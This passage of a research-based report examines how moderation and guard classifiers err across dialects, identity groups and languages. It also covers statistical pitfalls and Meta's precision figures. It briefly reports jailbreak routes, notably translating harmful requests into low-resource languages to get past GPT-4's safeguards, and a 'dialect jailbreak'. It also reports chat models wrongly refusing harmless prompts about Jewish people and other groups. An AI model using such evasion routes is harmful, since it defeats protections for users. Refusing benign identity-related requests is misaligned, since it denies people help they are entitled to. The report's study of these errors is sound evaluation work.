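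All these rates treat the annotators' labels as correct, which is doubtful given the experiment, so Sap and colleagues also ran the classifier on tweets without labels. In 56 million tweets sorted by inferred dialect, it gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for African American English and 18.5% for white-aligned English. The often-repeated finding that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive comes from this comparison. In a second collection, whose users had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. A smaller gap makes sense there, since many African Americans don't use the dialect in every tweet. Both comparisons assume that the groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which Sap and colleagues did not test.

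To test whether the problem came from one dataset, Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five. In nearly every comparison, the classifier flagged tweets in African American English more often than white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset again had the largest gap, labeling 17.3% of tweets in African American English and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets as offensive. Even a classifier trained on labels from expert annotators, who were feminist and anti-racist activists, flagged tweets in African American English as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned tweets, though both rates were low (2.3% and 1.2%).

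Individual words explained some of these gaps. A reclaimed spelling of the n-word was fifteen times as common in the African American English tweets as in the white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing it, most gaps narrowed and a few reversed. The 2017 classifier now labeled fewer of the African American English tweets as hate speech (57.8%) than of the white-aligned ones (64.5%), as one would hope. Other gaps remained or grew. Among tweets containing "bitch", a classifier trained on the largest dataset labeled 7.4% of the African American English tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

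Davidson and colleagues concede that the two sets of tweets might contain different amounts of real abuse. Differences in topic may also explain part of the apparent effect of dialect. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that some topics in that largest dataset were both more common in African American English and more likely to be labeled abusive.

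Researchers built these classifiers to test the data, so the percentages don't describe any platform's own system. But Perspective showed the same tendency in examples that Sap and colleagues tried. Speakers of the dialect understand "I saw him yesterday" and "I saw his ass yesterday" as equally harmless, but Perspective scored the first at 6% and the second at 95%.

### Reclaimed words and friendly insults

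A slur that outsiders use as an attack can express pride or affection when members of the targeted group use it. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) ran 29 tests on two research models and two commercial services, with each test isolating one ability a hate-speech classifier needs. One test uses reclaimed slurs in harmless sentences such as "We fought hard for queer rights." According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four systems classified about 18% to 40% of these cases correctly, and the commercial services did worst.

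The same systems were almost perfect on harmless profanity, such as "That's a great fucking idea." Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which contains plenty of harmless swearing and very few slurs used in solidarity. Dixon and colleagues gave the same explanation for "gay". It suggests that more examples would help, but they would not help with a sentence that is friendly from one speaker and hateful from another.

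Drag queens often use "mock impoliteness", trading insults in a way that helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, warned that toxicity scoring that ignores this function could harm the people it is meant to protect. They scored tweets by prominent American drag queens and found that a significant number of the accounts were rated more toxic than those of white nationalists. This partly reflects how toxicity is defined. A white nationalist who argues politely for expelling people from a country will get a low score for rudeness even if the classifier makes no mistake.

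This difficulty is smaller with chatbots, because a message to a chatbot is not aimed at another person it might insult. The difficulty returns when a user asks for help with a post, a translation or a comedy routine, because the guard classifier then has to assess text without information about its intended audience.

### Mentions of identity groups in guard classifiers

In their audit, Stranisci and colleagues ran three open guard classifiers on sentences from the web and sorted the sentences by the groups they mention. For each group, the table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged. The first column of figures is for one of the older filters in the audit, which flags any sentence containing a word on a blocklist of sexual vocabulary.

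| Sentences mentioning | Sexual-word blocklist | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

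All three guard classifiers flagged mentions of transgender people at least about one and a half times as often as mentions of cisgender people. They may be reacting to the identity word, as the Wikipedia classifier did. But the blocklist's rate rises by a similar proportion, which suggests that web pages may mention transgender people more often in sexual text and that the classifiers may be flagging the sexual content. Comparing only sentences without blocklisted words would help to separate these explanations, but the published rates aren't broken down that way. A blocklist match also doesn't prove that a sentence is pornographic, since blocklists catch sex education and plain references to the body too.

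Neither explanation fits mentions of non-binary people well. The blocklist matched 66.9% of these mentions, a higher share than for mentions of women, but Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge flagged them slightly less often than mentions of men.

The Central American figures are so extreme that they probably reflect the source pages more than the region. Nearly every sentence contained a blocklisted sexual word, while only 0.2% matched a list of racist and misogynist slurs. Adult advertising that sorts people by nationality would produce this pattern, but news or travel writing would not. This is an inference, because Stranisci and colleagues do not describe the pages. A rate of 0.2% implies a sample of more than 400 sentences, so the result isn't due to a tiny sample. But several hundred sentences could still come from a few websites that repeat the same template, and the audit's confidence intervals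 for these rates treat every sentence as independent evidence. East Asian mentions look similar, with 82.2% matching the blocklist and Qwen3Guard flagging 82.7%.

The percentages in the table don't show how often ordinary prose is flagged. Stranisci and colleagues state that they calculated the rates on sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged. That can't be quite right, because the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%, and they would add up to at least 100% if every sentence had a flag. The three guard classifiers flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged.

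Studies of refusals by chat models avoid the problem of unknown web pages, although they don't test a separate guard classifier. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 open models on several benchmarks, including ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. An earlier Llama model refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

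Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for the opposite mistake, failing to refuse harmful requests. They took 800 such requests, such as one for an essay on why a group should not hold senior jobs, and inserted the names of 41 groups in turn. Only the name changed, so the rest of the text can't explain differences in refusal. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all refused more often when the target was Jewish, Muslim or Mexican than when it was American, Canadian or French. Gemini and Llama also refused more often for transgender targets than for men and women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

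Across the two studies, models refused more of the abusive requests about Jewish people, but also wrongly refused more of the harmless ones. A lower threshold for text about Jewish people would produce both results. The studies tested different models, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

### Dialect in newer models

These studies vary whom a text is about, whereas the early research on African American English examined how people write. Sabadin and colleagues tested two current guard classifiers across eleven languages, but not across dialects of English. Some indirect evidence comes from reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people prefer. Like guard classifiers, reward models are often language models trained to judge text, but they rank answers by preference instead of enforcing a rule.

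In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, then used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English. The models chose the better answer four percentage points less often on the rewritten text, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favoured an answer that supplied a number when the question was rewritten as "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another model made the opposite mistake on a question about where to have a sick dog put down, favouring a sympathetic answer in mainstream English but a refusal when the answers were in dialect.

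All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream English than to the rewritten versions. But this result did not hold for 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, where six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. The rewriting software may explain part of the first result, since speakers of the dialect had rated one tool's output as only moderately natural. The human-written texts were also an imperfect test, because they came without prompts and reward models normally score responses to prompts. The results from Mire and colleagues give developers a good reason to test guard classifiers on dialect, but can't be used to predict the size of the gap.

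*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who state their identity with users who only write in dialect. When the user's message included "I'm Black Male", the chat model Gemma-3-12B failed to complete the task 7.5 percentage points more often than when it included "I'm White Male". Giving the instruction in African American English instead removed almost all of this difference, which the paper calls a "dialect jailbreak".

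The study's counts support a more modest reading. Of 1,743 failures, only 38 were refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. When users stated no identity, the model gave 116 evasive replies to instructions in African American English and 95 to the same instructions in standard English. Dialect seems to have mattered little, and the main difference was whether users had described themselves.

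### Which groups a guard layer exposes

Error gaps by dialect and identity were serious on platforms partly because the rules were about speech. When enforcing a rule against insults, it is easy to mistake a dialect's affectionate use of rough words for abuse. Many guard layers also enforce rules about speech, covering hate, harassment and sexual content, so they risk the same error gaps.

The strictest guard classifiers enforce rules about topics, so a question about growing a virus looks dangerous in any dialect. The people most likely to be wrongly flagged are therefore probably those who need these topics for their work, such as biologists and security staff. The cause could be the same as for "gay" on Wikipedia. If most training examples containing the word "exploit" come from attackers, the classifier will also flag an engineer trying to fix one. Some of these blocks are deliberate,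 as with the safety margin in Anthropic's biology classifier. This account is a prediction from how the classifiers work, and developers could test it by comparing false-positive rates between occupations.

A company can ask a biologist for proof of employment and relax the rules for verified laboratories, but it can't reasonably ask people to prove that they speak a dialect or belong to a minority before it reads their messages fairly. Errors that fall more heavily on a profession therefore need different remedies from errors that fall more heavily on a dialect or identity group, even where the same statistical mistake causes both.

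A wrong block in a chat is also usually less damaging than the removal of a public post, because it doesn't keep other people from reading anything, and the user can rephrase and try again. But some users have to rephrase more than others. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which speakers of African American English said they switched to mainstream English before using a language system and found this frustrating. Repeated flags could also count against a user if the developer reviews whole accounts. And some users can't avoid the sensitive vocabulary. A transgender person asking about surgery needs both the identity word and words for the body, so the effect on them is the same whichever one triggers the classifier.

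### Remedies and their costs

Dixon and colleagues tried to repair the Wikipedia classifier by rebalancing its training data. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They chose the passages so that each identity term appeared in toxic and harmless text in the usual proportion, and matched them by length because toxic comments tend to be short. The variation in false-positive rates between identity terms fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages slightly increased the variation, so the extra data alone did not explain the improvement. Rebalancing barely changed performance on ordinary comments.

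Nobody had to label the new text, but this method left most of the variation in place and worked only for a list of 51 terms that the researchers had chosen. Encyclopedia articles contain the word "gay" in harmless sentences, but they contain no banter and very little dialect. To rebalance for African American English, a developer would need harmless examples from people who speak it. Machine-generated examples may be a poor substitute, because the reward models in Mire and colleagues' study treated machine-rewritten text very differently from human-written text.

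Giving annotators more context, as Sap and colleagues did, addresses the labels directly. But the developer must then infer each author's dialect or race, usually with error-prone software, and annotators must decide how that information should affect their labels. Davidson and colleagues ask what a moderator should do when a white user directs a reclaimed slur at a Black user. Labels that treat the slur as acceptable everywhere would miss that case. Even if annotators have information about the author, the finished classifier usually won't receive it.

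Raising the threshold reduces false positives for everyone, including speakers of the dialect, but Sabadin and colleagues point out that the classifier will then miss more of the abuse aimed at those speakers. Sometimes it is better to change what the system does with a high score. Dixon and colleagues observe that the same biased scores do different harm depending on their use. A site that deletes high-scoring comments silences people who write "gay", while a site that holds every comment for review, highest scores first, may publish theirs sooner. In a guard layer, sending a doubtful request to a less capable model harms the user less than refusing it.

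Choosing between these remedies requires separate measurements for each group, since an average can hide the problem completely. Dixon and colleagues give the example of an invented classifier that scores comments about tall, average and short people. Within each group, it ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one 93% of the time. Across all comments, the figure is only 79%, because the classifier gives everything about short people a higher score. A single threshold would therefore flag many harmless comments about short people. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach with measures that compare how scores are distributed in each group, and with a large set of real comments that annotators had labelled for mentions of identity.

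For guard classifiers, the main difficulty in measuring these errors is the amount of data needed. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages from one group and 1% from another, a thousand harmless messages from each would produce about five and ten false flags, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chat logs are also private and don't record the user's race or dialect. Developers can write test messages instead, as Röttger and colleagues did, but these may not reflect how people talk to a chatbot. For dialect, the most useful test would be to run the guard classifier, at its production threshold, on a large set of paired messages that make the same request in two dialects, written by people who speak both.

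## Errors across languages

Classifiers have the most training data for English, which includes African American English. For many other languages, platforms had little data, and for some they had no classifier. In these languages, the main error was often failing to catch harmful posts, which is harder to notice than a wrong removal because no user gets a message about it.

### Missed harm in Myanmar and Ethiopia

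Before 2018, people in Myanmar used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and to incite violence. BSR (2018), a consultancy that Facebook hired to assess the platform's effect on human rights there, found that most local people it consulted worried more about their safety than about Facebook removing too much content. One of them called the Community Standards "mostly fine" but badly enforced.

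In *Update on Myanmar*, Su (2018) admitted on Facebook's behalf that the company had been "too slow". In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook itself found only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar. It relied largely on user reports for the rest, but received few. More than 90% of phones in the country used Zawgyi, a way of encoding Burmese that is incompatible with the global standard, so their owners couldn't properly read Facebook's help pages. Poor support for Burmese therefore weakened both Facebook's detection software and the user reports that should have caught what the software missed.

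By the second quarter of 2018, the share that Facebook itself found had risen to 52%. This was progress, but the figure, like Meta's later one of more than 90%, leaves out violations that nobody found. If 1,000 hateful posts had appeared, and users had reported 60 and Facebook had found another 65, the share would be 52% even with 875 posts still up. Facebook (2018) later reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in the third quarter, a count that also leaves out whatever it missed.

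Much the same happened in Ethiopia, where war broke out in the north in late 2020. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) draws on interviews and internal documents leaked by a former employee. The company had no hate-speech classifier for Ethiopia in 2020, and its removal software couldn't read the local typeface. It put Amharic and Oromo on a list of priority languages for the first half of 2021, months after the war began. In an internal document from that year, the company rated its capacity to deal with violent content in Ethiopia at zero out of three.

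Some of the abuse used expressions that a list of slurs translated from English wouldn't contain, such as "daytime hyena" for Tigrayans. A moderator told Amnesty International that when moderators reported new terms like this, a response could take months. Meta replied in 2023 that it could now review content in Ethiopia's four most spoken languages. The investigations established that Meta had left whole languages almost uncovered, but neither measured how much hate it had missed.

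### Wrong removals in Arabic, missed harm in Hebrew

In a 2022 review, BSR examined how Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts during the fighting in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR found more wrongful removals per user in Arabic and more missed violations in Hebrew, though both mistakes occurred in both languages.

Adding a classifier can replace one error with another. BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, because the dialect is less common and the reviewers who labelled the training data often didn't understand it. Other causes had little to do with classifiers. Meta's rule against praising terrorist organisations, which reflects US law, affected Palestinians more because Hamas governed Gaza. A contractor also hid #AlAqsa from search results by copying terms from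 a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, although many people were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque.

BSR couldn't determine how much each cause contributed. Meta had no metric for missed harm, and nobody knew how common violations were among Arabic and Hebrew speakers in the two territories. More removals in Arabic could partly reflect more violations, but that wouldn't explain the posts BSR judged Meta had removed by mistake.

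In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. The changes included a system, launched in November 2024, that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to know the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates. Citing limited resources, it also decided not to track how common attacks on particular groups are. Outsiders therefore still can't tell whether antisemitic or Islamophobic posts have become more or less common.

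Perspective also made opposite errors in different languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. They also cite other research in which it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

### Five systems in eleven languages

To compare languages properly, researchers need to run the same system on similar texts in each one and count both kinds of error. Sabadin and colleagues did this in 2026 with five open systems:

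- a list of offensive words, which its makers had built largely by translating an Italian list;
- a multilingual toxicity classifier;
- two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters;
- PolyGuard, a guard classifier with 7 billion parameters whose training covered all eleven languages.

The test sentences came from HateCheck and its multilingual successor, whose cases native-speaking experts wrote or checked. One set contained about 140 cases per language of implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The other contained harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it, a negated insult or friendly swearing. The guard models classified at least 418 of these per language.

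Sabadin and colleagues measured how well each system separated the two sets using AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of hateful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen hateful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if two hateful sentences score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the hateful sentence scores higher in three of the four pairs of one hateful and one harmless sentence, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect system gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Because AUC covers all thresholds, a developer can't improve it by moving the threshold.

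Native speakers who had labelled the same cases served as the standard of comparison. They gave verdicts instead of scores, so Sabadin and colleagues measured the annotators' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases they labelled correctly. For a yes-or-no verdict, this equals the AUC. Annotators' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.99, depending on the language.

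Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 did reliably worse than the annotators, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the standard was low because annotators had called 55% of the cases intended as harmless hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. The English standard was unusually high because HateCheck kept only cases where most annotators agreed with the intended label, but the result is similar without English, with 46 of the remaining 50 combinations falling short.

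Larger models did better in most languages. Average AUC across nine of them rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the large Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. In Arabic, AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people write it online, it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92 on those cases, so the sentences weren't too obscure to judge. A developer who looked only at the average might not notice that two languages had gained almost nothing.

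### Why false positives alone mislead

The table gives the errors of the two larger guard models at the settings Sabadin and colleagues used, for five of the eleven languages.

| Language | Large Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Large Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
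| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Romanised Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The large Qwen3Guard flagged 19.9% of the harmless Hindi sentences and 22.9% of the hateful ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Yet if a report gave only false positives, Hindi speakers would appear to get the fairest treatment from both models. At the extreme, the word list had no false positives but missed all of the hate, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, and matched nothing in Latin letters.

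Across the eleven languages, the word list wrongly flagged more text in languages where it had more words and missed more hate where it had fewer. In English it flagged 52.7% of the harmless cases and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones, while in Arabic it flagged 4.3% of the harmless cases and missed all the hateful ones. Meta had a similar pattern of errors, with more wrongful removals in Arabic, for which it had a classifier, and more missed harm in Hebrew, for which it did not.

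The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hateful sentences in romanised Hindi, but it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless ones.

Sabadin and colleagues also stress PolyGuard's errors in Arabic. It missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi, and this finding is solid. It also flagged more harmless text in Arabic than in any other language, but that difference is doubtful because their own statistical test found that PolyGuard's false-positive rates varied between languages no more than chance would produce.

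### How large a gap chance produces

Some difference between the best and worst language will appear in any test, even if a system treats all languages equally. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a researcher tests it on 100 cases per language. The standard error of each measured rate is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100, which is 3 percentage points. One language might come out at 8% and another at 12% by luck. The researcher then picks out the highest and the lowest of ten such results, which on average lie about 3.08 standard errors apart:

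expected gap ≈ 3.08 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ cases per language)

This gives an expected gap of 9.2 points, which matches the simulation by Sabadin and colleagues. A ranking of the ten languages could easily show about 5% at the top and 15% at the bottom even if the languages don't differ. With 400 cases per language, the expected gap is still 4.6 points, because halving the gap takes four times as many cases. Comparing more languages widens the gap, to 11.1 points for twenty languages with 100 cases each.

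A bootstrap interval, the usual way to express such uncertainty, doesn't work well for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. A bootstrap repeatedly redraws the sample and recalculates the result. Because this gap can never be negative, the intervals in their simulations never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

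Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. The researcher shuffles the results among the languages many times, which removes any real difference between them, and checks how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the observed one. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in hate missed by the large Qwen3Guard, with or without Hindi. The gap was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, and 54.9 without Hindi, compared with 20.1.

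If the error rate is 10% in the other languages, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language that is 10 points worse, and about 800 to detect one that is 5 points worse. It needs that many harmful cases and that many harmless ones for each kind of harm. With 200 of each per language, a test of eleven languages would need 4,400 cases for hate speech alone.

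Those numbers also hold only if the cases are independent. HateCheck includes many cases made from templates by changing the group named in a sentence, and each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate. This made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent cases. The 140 or so cases per language therefore give only about as much information as 50 independent ones, and adding more sentences from the same templates would hardly help.

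### How far the test applies to guard layers

Like the audit of web sentences by Stranisci and colleagues, this test used guard models outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. A guard model might reasonably flag a hateful quotation even when the user is condemning it, or pass a nasty opinion that contains no request. The absolute error rates are therefore poor estimates of how often a guard layer would err in normal use. The differences between languages are harder to dismiss, because a broad policy wouldn't explain catching 91% of implicit hate in English and 37% in Arabic. Some of the difference could still come from the test sentences, which follow the same categories in each language but aren't translations of one another.

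HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some of it may be in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores. None of the eleven languages is very low-resource, so the test probably understates the gap for languages such as Amharic or Burmese.

All three researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and Kingston advises it. The company would benefit if readers decided that existing moderation relies too much on vocabulary. The test included no Tuteliq product, and anyone can check the figures because the code and the output for every case are public. The researchers' broader theory, that systems designed to recognise behaviour would treat languages more equally, remains untested.

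### Benchmarks on requests to chatbots

Results on chatbot requests are more encouraging, at least for guard models with multilingual training. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages. PolyGuard scored 91.2% in English and 84.9% in Arabic, and a mid-sized Qwen3Guard scored 92.1% and 88.4%. WildGuard, trained only on English data, scored 93.9% in English but 17.3% in Arabic, which means it caught only about a tenth of the toxic Arabic prompts.

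These high Arabic scores seem to contradict the near-chance results on implicit hate. One reason for the difference may be that toxic prompts often contain explicit words, which are easier to recognise. Another may be that F1 can be high for a classifier that flags everything, if most of the prompts are harmful. The results for Llama Guard 3 in *SingGuard* (2026) imply that about three quarters of the RTP-LX prompts in that test were harmful, in which case flagging everything would give an F1 of 86%. If the test of PolyGuard used a similar mixture, its 84.9% in Arabic could reflect accurate classification or just a tendency to flag most Arabic text.

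Llama Guard 3's results again show that a good score on one measure can hide a bad score on another. On RTP-LX, 95% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, but it caught only 29% of the harmful prompts. On PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark of about 29,000 exchanges in 17 languages, its precision on requests was 96%, but it caught only 58% of the harmful ones. It caught a similar share of the chatbot's harmful answers, 57%. Llama Guard supports only eight languages, so part of this test was in languages it doesn't support.

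Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, tested six guard models on real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They compared five languages from MrGuard's training data (English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian) with three that were not in it. MrGuard's F1 was 91.5% in the trained languages and 92.7% in the others. Llama Guard 3 also scored slightly higher in the second group, at 69.5% compared with 67.4%. On MultiJail, a set of prompts for testing jailbreaks across languages, WildGuard fell from 74.8% to 50.8%, while MrGuard lost about one point. These figures are averages over a few languages, so they could hide differences between languages, as an average would have hidden the results for Arabic and Hindi in the eleven-language test.

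The origin of the test text also matters. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes PolyGuardPrompts as combining real multilingual conversations with human-checked machine translations of an English dataset. Translation lets researchers compare the same request across languages, but it tends to lose slang, spelling habits and local references. *PL-Guard* (2025) introduced a manually annotated Polish benchmark partly in response to this reliance on translation. Text written by native speakers often has no equivalent in other languages, which makes it harder to compare results across them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) points out this problem in LinguaSafe, a benchmark in 12 languages that mixes translated and native prompts.

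*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of test cases that language models wrote directly in each of 13 language settings, using rules taken from local AI regulations. Each unsafe seed request has a safe counterpart that differs as little as possible except in intent. Five language models labelled the cases, and a case stayed in the benchmark only if at least four agreed. Even after this vote had removed the most disputed cases, annotators who spoke each language agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time on average, in a sample of 80 cases per language. The benchmark includes no African language.

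Two recent projects address that omission. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests guard models against policies written for African settings, and every model family scored highest in English. The best English scores exceeded 97%, which the paper calls a "deceptive ceiling" for languages with fewer resources. *AfriGuard* (2026) pairs safety data in ten African languages with English translations, so developers can check whether a model judges the same request differently in different languages.

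### Whether native-speaker tests are still needed

A multilingual base model reduces the training data a developer needs in each language. Yang and colleagues trained MrGuard on 30,000 English examples and only 6,000 in other languages. In *CREST* (2025), the smaller of two guard models scored about as well on average in low-resource languages it had not trained on as in those it had. So what a guard model learns in English can carry over to languages for which nobody collected safety data.

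A developer can't tell whether a guard model's performance in English has carried over to another language without testing it in that language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that a guard model can score well on English benchmarks while doing much worse in other languages. This problem is easier to overlook than it was on social-media platforms. Meta knew that it had no Hebrew classifier, whereas a guard model with a multilingual base gives a verdict in every language, even where that verdict is little better than a guess. PolyGuard was trained on both Arabic and Hindi, so developers can't rely on a list of supported languages in place of testing.

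Chatbots also let people exploit weak safeguards in languages they don't speak. On Facebook, hatred in Amharic mainly endangered people in places where others read Amharic. A chatbot user, by contrast, can translate a dangerous request into whichever language the safeguards handle worst, then translate the answer back. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages raised their success rate against GPT-4's own safeguards from under 1% to 79%. That result concerns an old model's training, not a separate guard layer, but it shows why a developer can't ignore a language just because few customers use it.

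Translated tests may be adequate for some kinds of harm. A request for help with growing a virus has to mention much the same materials and steps in any language, and an attacker may well use machine translation. Harassment, threats and hate depend far more on local expressions, so developers need native speakers to write both the harmful cases and their harmless look-alikes, including in the mixed languages and informal scripts people use online. Qwen3Guard's developers report coverage of 119 languages. Testing each with 200 harmful and 200 harmless cases would take 47,600 cases for a single kind of harm, so most of the languages will probably go untested. Developers can at least publish which languages native speakers have tested and, as Sabadin and colleagues advise, avoid treating a lack of flags in the others as evidence that nothing harmful happened.

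## Thresholds, rare harms and the cost of a wrong block

Harmful text often makes up a quarter or more of the test sets that researchers use to compare dialects and languages. Real traffic contains much less, and hardly any of the gravest harms. A classifier with the same error rates on two rules can therefore be correct on nine in ten of the items it flags for a common harm but fewer than one in a hundred for a rare one. It may still be worth using for the rare harm if that harm is serious enough.

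### How the base rate sets precision

Precision depends on the base rate, the false-positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a classifier checks 10 million items, detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless items. The table shows the results for two base rates.

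| | Base rate of 1% | Base rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Items that break the rule | 100,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 90,000 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | 9,900 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | about 90% | about 0.9% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes, but precision falls sharply because there are a thousand times fewer violations to find. In both cases, someone who sends only harmless messages can expect one wrong flag per thousand messages. But a flag is much weaker evidence against the sender in the second case. More than 99% of flagged items there are harmless, so a company that suspended accounts after a single flag would mostly punish innocent people.

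To reach 90% precision at the lower base rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 10 of the 10 million items, or one in a million. A developer would struggle to confirm a rate that low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would have to test about three million harmless requests without one wrong flag, and someone would have to verify that all three million are harmless.

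### Meta's precision after January 2025

Meta's totals resemble the first column of the table. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and less than 0.1% by mistake. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, Meta put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures are averages over all of Meta's rules. Common violations dominate them, so precision on a rare violation could be far lower without changing them much.

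Meta began publishing these global figures after announcing in January 2025 that its automated systems had been removing too many harmless posts. It said it would focus those systems on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For lesser violations, it would generally wait for a user's report, and it would require more confidence before removing a post.

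Requiring more confidence usually raises precision but lets more violations through. Suppose that, in the first column, a higher threshold cuts wrong flags from 0.1% to 0.02% of harmless items and detection from 90% to 60%. Precision rises to 97%, but missed violations rise from 10,000 to 40,000. Readers therefore also need to know what happened to prevalence to judge a change like Meta's.

Meta reported fewer mistakes in the US in the first half of 2025 and said the trend continued in the third quarter. Prevalence stayed level in most categories, but in the third quarter it rose for nudity and for violent and graphic content on both platforms, and for bullying and harassment on Facebook. Meta attributed these increases largely to new training and workflows that affected how reviewers labelled the samples behind the estimates. That may well be right, but it means the estimates can't show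 how much extra harm the looser enforcement let through. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about 0.15% to about 0.20% of views, which Meta attributed to real-world events.

The global precision figures begin in the third quarter of 2025, so they don't show what precision was before the change. Judging by the published numbers, Meta seems to have reduced its mistakes without a large rise in violations, though a moderate rise is possible.

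Developers of guard layers can copy part of this approach by requiring more confidence before blocking a lesser harm, such as a rude joke, but they can't wait for a bystander to report it. For lesser harms, they have to rely more on the chat model's own training.

### A deliberately wide safety margin

For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

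The margin makes it likely that a dangerous request will still be blocked if the classifier slightly misjudges it. It also protects against minor jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets just past the classifier reaches only the harmless material at the edge. A jailbreak has to go much further to reach the behaviour that Anthropic is worried about.

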